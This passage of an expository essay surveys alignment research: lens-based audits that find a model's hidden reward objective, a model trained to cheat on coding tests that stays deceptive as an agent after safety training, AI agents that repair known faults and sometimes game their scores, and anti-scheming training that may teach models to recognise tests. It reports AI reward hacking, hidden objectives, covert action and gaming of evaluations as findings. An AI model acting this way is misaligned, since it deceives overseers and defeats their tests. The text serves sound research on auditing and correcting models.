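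Gurnee and colleagues later applied the Jacobian lens to the same model. They gave it questions unrelated to the biases, requests that would bring them out (such as one for a banana bread recipe), and questions about itself. For all three kinds of prompt, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's responses. Neither word appeared for a similar model without the hidden objective. An older method that leaves out the correction J_ℓ found neither word in the model with the hidden objective.

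The researchers knew the objective and chose the two words to match it, so this was not a blind audit. Someone who didn't know the objective would have found the two words in a list with "chat", "assistant" and "bot". A careful auditor might still have wondered how "reward" was related to banana bread. Adebayo and colleagues found the same limitation in classifiers, where explanation methods could confirm a shortcut that people already suspected but seldom revealed an unknown one.

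Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model in which reinforcement learning had helped to create the fault. MacDiarmid and colleagues had first trained it on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, where it learned to cheat and to misbehave in other ways. Further safety training made it behave well in conversation but not when it worked as a coding agent. Using 40 ordinary coding requests, Gurnee and colleagues counted how often the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" after each stage. They found:

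- almost none in a comparison model that had neither read the documents nor gone through reinforcement learning
- many after the documents alone
- more after reinforcement learning on coding tasks
- fewer, but still some, after safety training.

The lens could therefore have warned developers that the safety training was incomplete, even though conversational tests suggested that it had worked. But the words were already common before the model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, so they may reflect training on a lot of text about cheating as well as a tendency to cheat. The lens also showed nothing on requests unrelated to coding, so an auditor would have had to examine coding requests to see the warning.

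Outside experiments, nobody has a set of correct answers to check against. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a model built for long tasks that showed new kinds of failure when employees began using it. Tests before deployment had missed these failures. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, and restored limited access after adding safeguards. People learned what the model would do by using it, which supports the claim that experts find this hard to predict.

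ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements from November 2026 under which OpenAI gives four outside organisations access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Among them, Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training, and Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Even with full access, an audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because at OpenAI there will be nobody who knows, as the organisers of a blind audit do, whether the auditors missed something.

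### Correcting models by trial and error

Correcting a known fault may not require much insight. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten faults, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, reward hacking and compliance with disguised harmful requests, and had AI agents try to reduce them in a small language model. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.

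An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then tested the result and returned scores without showing the agent the test questions. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (best possible score − old score)

If a model improves from 0.40 to 0.55 and the best possible score is 1, it has closed 0.15/0.60 = 25% of the gap. The agents aimed to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five tests. With shares of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.37 but the geometric mean is 0.25. The geometric mean is zero if any share is zero, so a method had to improve the model's score on every test. This made it harder to succeed by exploiting a quirk of one test. The researchers also rejected methods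 that significantly reduced the model's general ability.

The agents reduced all ten faults. For each one, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further checks worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size, and nearly always reduced the fault in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. But the agents did not eliminate the faults. In two comparison runs on flattery, for example, they closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

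In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours and with only about 2,400 examples, Sonnet 5 brought the early version's score on a combined measure of the ten faults to 65%, close to the released version's 72%. The early version had already received some training related to these faults.

Few of the methods relied on knowing what caused the fault inside the model. The agents trained the model on its own unflattering answers in 98% of the methods used against flattery, and trained it to prefer better answers to worse ones in 95% of those used against power-seeking. The main exception was compliance with disguised harmful requests, where the agents combined ordinary training with editing a direction in the model's internal activity that controls refusals. Earlier researchers had found that direction by analysing models,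 so an understanding of models' internals contributed to this repair, but the agents took it from the literature.

Chen and colleagues did need insight into the agents doing the repairs. They had monitors read the agents' work, including their chains of thought, and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, an agent had only resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score better by chance. None of the methods they report came from any of the 39 cases. A monitor also had to approve each agent's code before it could run, and each agent had to describe its method in a short paper so that people could check it.

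The approach depends on someone having already noticed the fault and built good tests for it, and Chen and colleagues point out that the agents have no target if a fault is new or rare. They also did not check whether the repairs would survive extensive further reinforcement learning. More generally, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that because much AI safety research involves judgements that are hard to check, automated researchers could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents detect. Developers would then wrongly believe they had solved the problem. Chen and colleagues chose faults with established tests partly to avoid this difficulty.

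### Corrections that depend on insight

Gurnee and colleagues derived a way to correct a model's behavior from their account of how the model works. If a model's silent reasoning uses the same internal patterns as the things it might say, changing what it would say about a situation should change how it behaves there. They collected 10,000 unfinished tasks, interrupted each with a question such as what the most honest course of action would be, and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer with a reflection on ethical principles. They didn't train it to behave differently in the tasks, and they never asked it to reflect during testing.

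In one test, researchers asked the model for a progress report after an agent had inserted a fake bug. In the other, they gave it a professional role with a hidden instruction to deceive. Graders scored its answers from 0 (honest) to 1 (deceptive). The last column gives the scores after the researchers removed the model's internal patterns for words related to ethics and reflection.

| Test | Before training | After training | After training, patterns removed |
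|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on a fake bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Role with a hidden instruction | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Removing the patterns undid most of the improvement on the first test and part of it on the second, so on the first test the training worked largely as the theory predicted. Insight into the model led to this repair and helped to check how it worked. However, the comparison is with an untreated model, so it doesn't show the repair is better than simply training on honest answers.

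Insight into a model's reasoning may be hardest to replace when checking whether a correction has worked. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI describes a joint project with Apollo Research that trained two models to reason, before acting, about a written rule against covert actions, such as withholding relevant information. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the models may also have become better at recognising tests, and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would produce the same figures. OpenAI acknowledges that its results depend on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning. The same fall would be weaker evidence that the training had worked if the model wrote down less of its reasoning, as Astra does.
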